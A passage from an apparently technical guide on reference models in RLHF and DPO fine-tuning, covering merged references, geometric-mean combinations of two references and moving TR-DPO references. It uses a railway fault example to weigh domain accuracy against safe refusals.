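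The averages also hide some losses. On ConvFinQA, which asks a series of questions about financial reports, the finance expert scored 74.4 and the merged model 67.6, but a nine-point gain on a sentiment test partly offset this drop in the average. The safety prompts were general, so they would have missed failures on harmful requests disguised as professional ones. The paper also doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests, so excessive caution would not have shown up either.

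Merging Qwen2.5's specialist mathematics model with its chat model made it worse at mathematics and less safe, whereas the same method made a coding model safer with little loss of ability. Randomly dropping half of each set of weight changes before adding the sets together helped, but not enough. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. If so, the ability to look up a fault code is probably safe to merge, but working out why two faults occur together may be closer to mathematics. The railway would have to test the two abilities separately.

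### Using the merged model as the reference

A team can freeze a merged model and use it as the reference like any other checkpoint. If the medical results carried over, the merged model would start with 98.3% safe answers, compared with 29.7% for the expert. With the expert as the reference, the reward would have to score safe answers 4.9β higher than unsafe ones to close that gap. But averaging or adding weights doesn't average the models' probabilities, so the merged model needs its own tests for coverage, refusals and bias.

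In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) tested a merged reference in reinforcement learning. They trained two SFT models on the same data with different random seeds and averaged their weights. Training started from one of the two, with a penalty for distance from the average. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, the resulting Llama 2 model won 102 comparisons with ordinary training, lost 62 and tied 335. On two other benchmarks, the advantage was smaller and within the noise. A Mistral model trained with the second SFT model alone as the reference did worse than one trained the ordinary way, so the average was a better reference than either SFT model alone.

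The best β was 0.01 with the merged reference and 0.2 with the ordinary one. At 0.01, the model trained with the ordinary reference produced gibberish. With the merged reference, a large β made answers shrink until they were almost empty, because an empty answer has no divergence to penalise.

The two parents had learned the same task from the same data, so we can learn little from this about merging a domain model with a chat model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues came closer to testing that when they ran DPO from a merge of a medical model and its official chat version. But they didn't try another reference from the same starting point, so we don't know how much the merged reference contributed.

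### Two penalties at once

Suppose the team penalises distance from two references, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with shares w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, and an overall weight β. For one prompt, the two divergences add up to

w₁ KL(π ‖ ρ₁) + w₂ KL(π ‖ ρ₂) = Σ π(y) [ ln π(y) − w₁ ln ρ₁(y) − w₂ ln ρ₂(y) ]

The last two terms are the logarithm of ρ₁(y)^w₁ · ρ₂(y)^w₂. Dividing that product by its sum over all answers, F, gives a proper set of probabilities, the weighted geometric mean:

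ρ(y) = ρ₁(y)^w₁ · ρ₂(y)^w₂ / F

The two penalties therefore equal KL(π ‖ ρ) − ln F. Since F doesn't depend on the model being trained, the two penalties have the same optimum as one penalty towards ρ. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this for any number of references.

In the example of the interlocking fault, the geometric mean of the chat and domain-adapted references with equal shares gives these results:

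| Model | A: correct, safe | B: correct, unsafe | C: fluent, wrong | D: refusal | A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reference | .057 | .019 | .851 | .073 | 3:1 |
| after training, β = 1 | .466 | .155 | .349 | .030 | 3:1 |
| after training, β = 0.5 | .728 | .243 | .027 | .002 | 3:1 |

Combining the two models gives a 3:1 ratio of safe to unsafe procedures, the geometric mean of the chat model's 9:1 and the domain model's 1:1. At β = 0.5, a model anchored to this combination is correct 97% of the time, compared with 80% for one anchored to the chat model alone, but it recommends the unsafe procedure 24% of the time instead of 8%. Giving the chat model three quarters of the weight would raise the ratio to 5.2:1 and, at β = 0.5, cut unsafe recommendations to 15% but raise wrong answers from 3% to 7%.

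Using two reference models gives a compromise between them on each answer, not the domain model's knowledge together with the chat model's caution. For example, the telecom model that Djuhera and colleagues tested answered 78% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 12% for the general chat version. If each model had one safe and one unsafe answer with those probabilities, their normalized equal-weight geometric mean would still give the unsafe answer a 41% probability. For harmful requests, it makes more sense to use the chat model alone, as Guo, Ma and colleagues did in their repair.

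A geometric mean also gives an answer zero probability if either model does. This is useful when the chat model has practically ruled out a dangerous shortcut, but it can also rule out a procedure that only the railway uses. Reversing the order of the models in the KL terms would avoid this, because the combined reference would then be the ordinary average, which gives some probability to every answer that either model does. In the example, however, the ordinary average would give A and B probabilities of .1045 and .1005. The chat model's 9:1 preference would almost disappear because that model gives both procedures so little probability.

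In DPO, two references are easy to use. The factor F cancels within each pair, so the combined reference's margin is the weighted average of the two models' margins. In reinforcement learning, each sampled answer needs a pass through both models.

#### What the tests found

The few experiments with several references are discouraging. Chegini and colleagues trained a model with equal penalties for moving away from each of two SFT models. It did no better than a model trained the ordinary way, although the averaged weights of the same two SFT models had worked well as a single reference.

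Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using seven chat models with up to 14 billion parameters as references. On a safety preference dataset, ordinary DPO with a single reference ranked more test pairs correctly than every method of combining all seven, for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, only one of the combination methods beat the single references, and only slightly. Several failed there with numerical errors, probably because the answers were longer. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference is little more than a check on grammatical coherence and that one is enough.

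That conclusion is too strong for a new domain. The test used 5,000 training pairs and measured only rankings, not what the model writes or refuses. Liu and colleagues, who judged written answers, found that changing the reference could matter a great deal. The test also combined references by adding up separate DPO losses or taking a harmonic mean, rather than a geometric mean. The harmonic mean stays much closer to whichever reference gives an answer the lowest probability. In the interlocking example, it would give A and B odds of about 8.7:1, instead of 3:1 with the geometric mean. The seven references came from five model families, which may have pulled the small model in conflicting directions. The railway's two candidates share a base model and might combine better, but nobody seems to have tried combining a domain model and a chat model built from the same base model.

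### References that move during training

A team can also update the reference as training goes on. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of doing this with DPO and called the method TR-DPO, for "trust region". A soft update blends the weights after every step:

θ_ref ← α θ + (1 − α) θ_ref

A hard update copies the trained model into the reference every τ steps. Training a Llama 3 8B SFT model on UltraFeedback gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 18.2 with a fixed reference, 27.3 with soft updates at α = 0.8, and 27.7 with a hard update every 32 steps. On the finished chat version of Llama 3, the gains were only two to three points. Training became unstable when the reference changed too fast, at α = 0.9 or with fewer than 16 steps between hard updates.

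Resetting the reference helps partly because it makes the gradient larger again. DPO gives a small weight to a pair it already counts as learned, but after a reset the model and the reference are identical, so the weight returns to 0.5. Resets might therefore help in a field that contradicts the original model, where DPO often stops before reversing a wrong ranking, but nobody has tested this directly.

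The price is greater distance from the original model. If each round reached its optimum before the next reset, n rounds would give

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β )

where π_0 is the original reference. In this ideal case, ten rounds at β = 1 end in the same place as one round at β = 0.1. Real training behaves differently. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that at the same large distance from the original model, TR-DPO wrote better answers than ordinary DPO with a smaller β.

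#### How small losses can add up

Small errors in the reward can compound when the reference moves. Suppose the reward scores the unsafe procedure 0.05 higher than the safe one. At β = 0.5, with the chat model as a fixed reference, the odds of the safe procedure fall from 9:1 to 8.1:1 and stay there, however long training lasts. If the reference is instead reset to the current policy after each round, and each round reaches its optimum, the odds fall to 1.2:1 after 20 resets.

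The penalty would stay small during a slow loss of refusals. If the refusal rate on some kind of request fell from 98% to 48% in ten steps of five percentage points, and the reference were updated after each step, the ten divergences would add up to about 0.11. The divergence from the original model would be 1.35.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes a similar argument about noisy preferences, that when a distorted model becomes the next reference, its distortion enters the next objective and can grow. No published experiment seems to have measured whether refusals erode in this way. GPT-4 rated answers from TR-DPO as more harmless than answers from ordinary DPO, but those models had trained on preferences about harmlessness. A moving reference strengthens whatever the preferences reward, and the railway's comparisons are about clearing faults rather than harmlessness. Gorbatovski and colleagues also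 tried two attacks on their models, but one succeeded every time against every model, so it couldn't have shown whether any of them had become easier to attack.

The railway could limit the risk by resetting the reference only for signalling prompts and keeping the original chat model as a fixed reference for dangerous requests. Before each reset, it should also compare the new checkpoint's refusals with those of the original chat model, because comparing only with the previous checkpoint would miss a slow decline in refusals.
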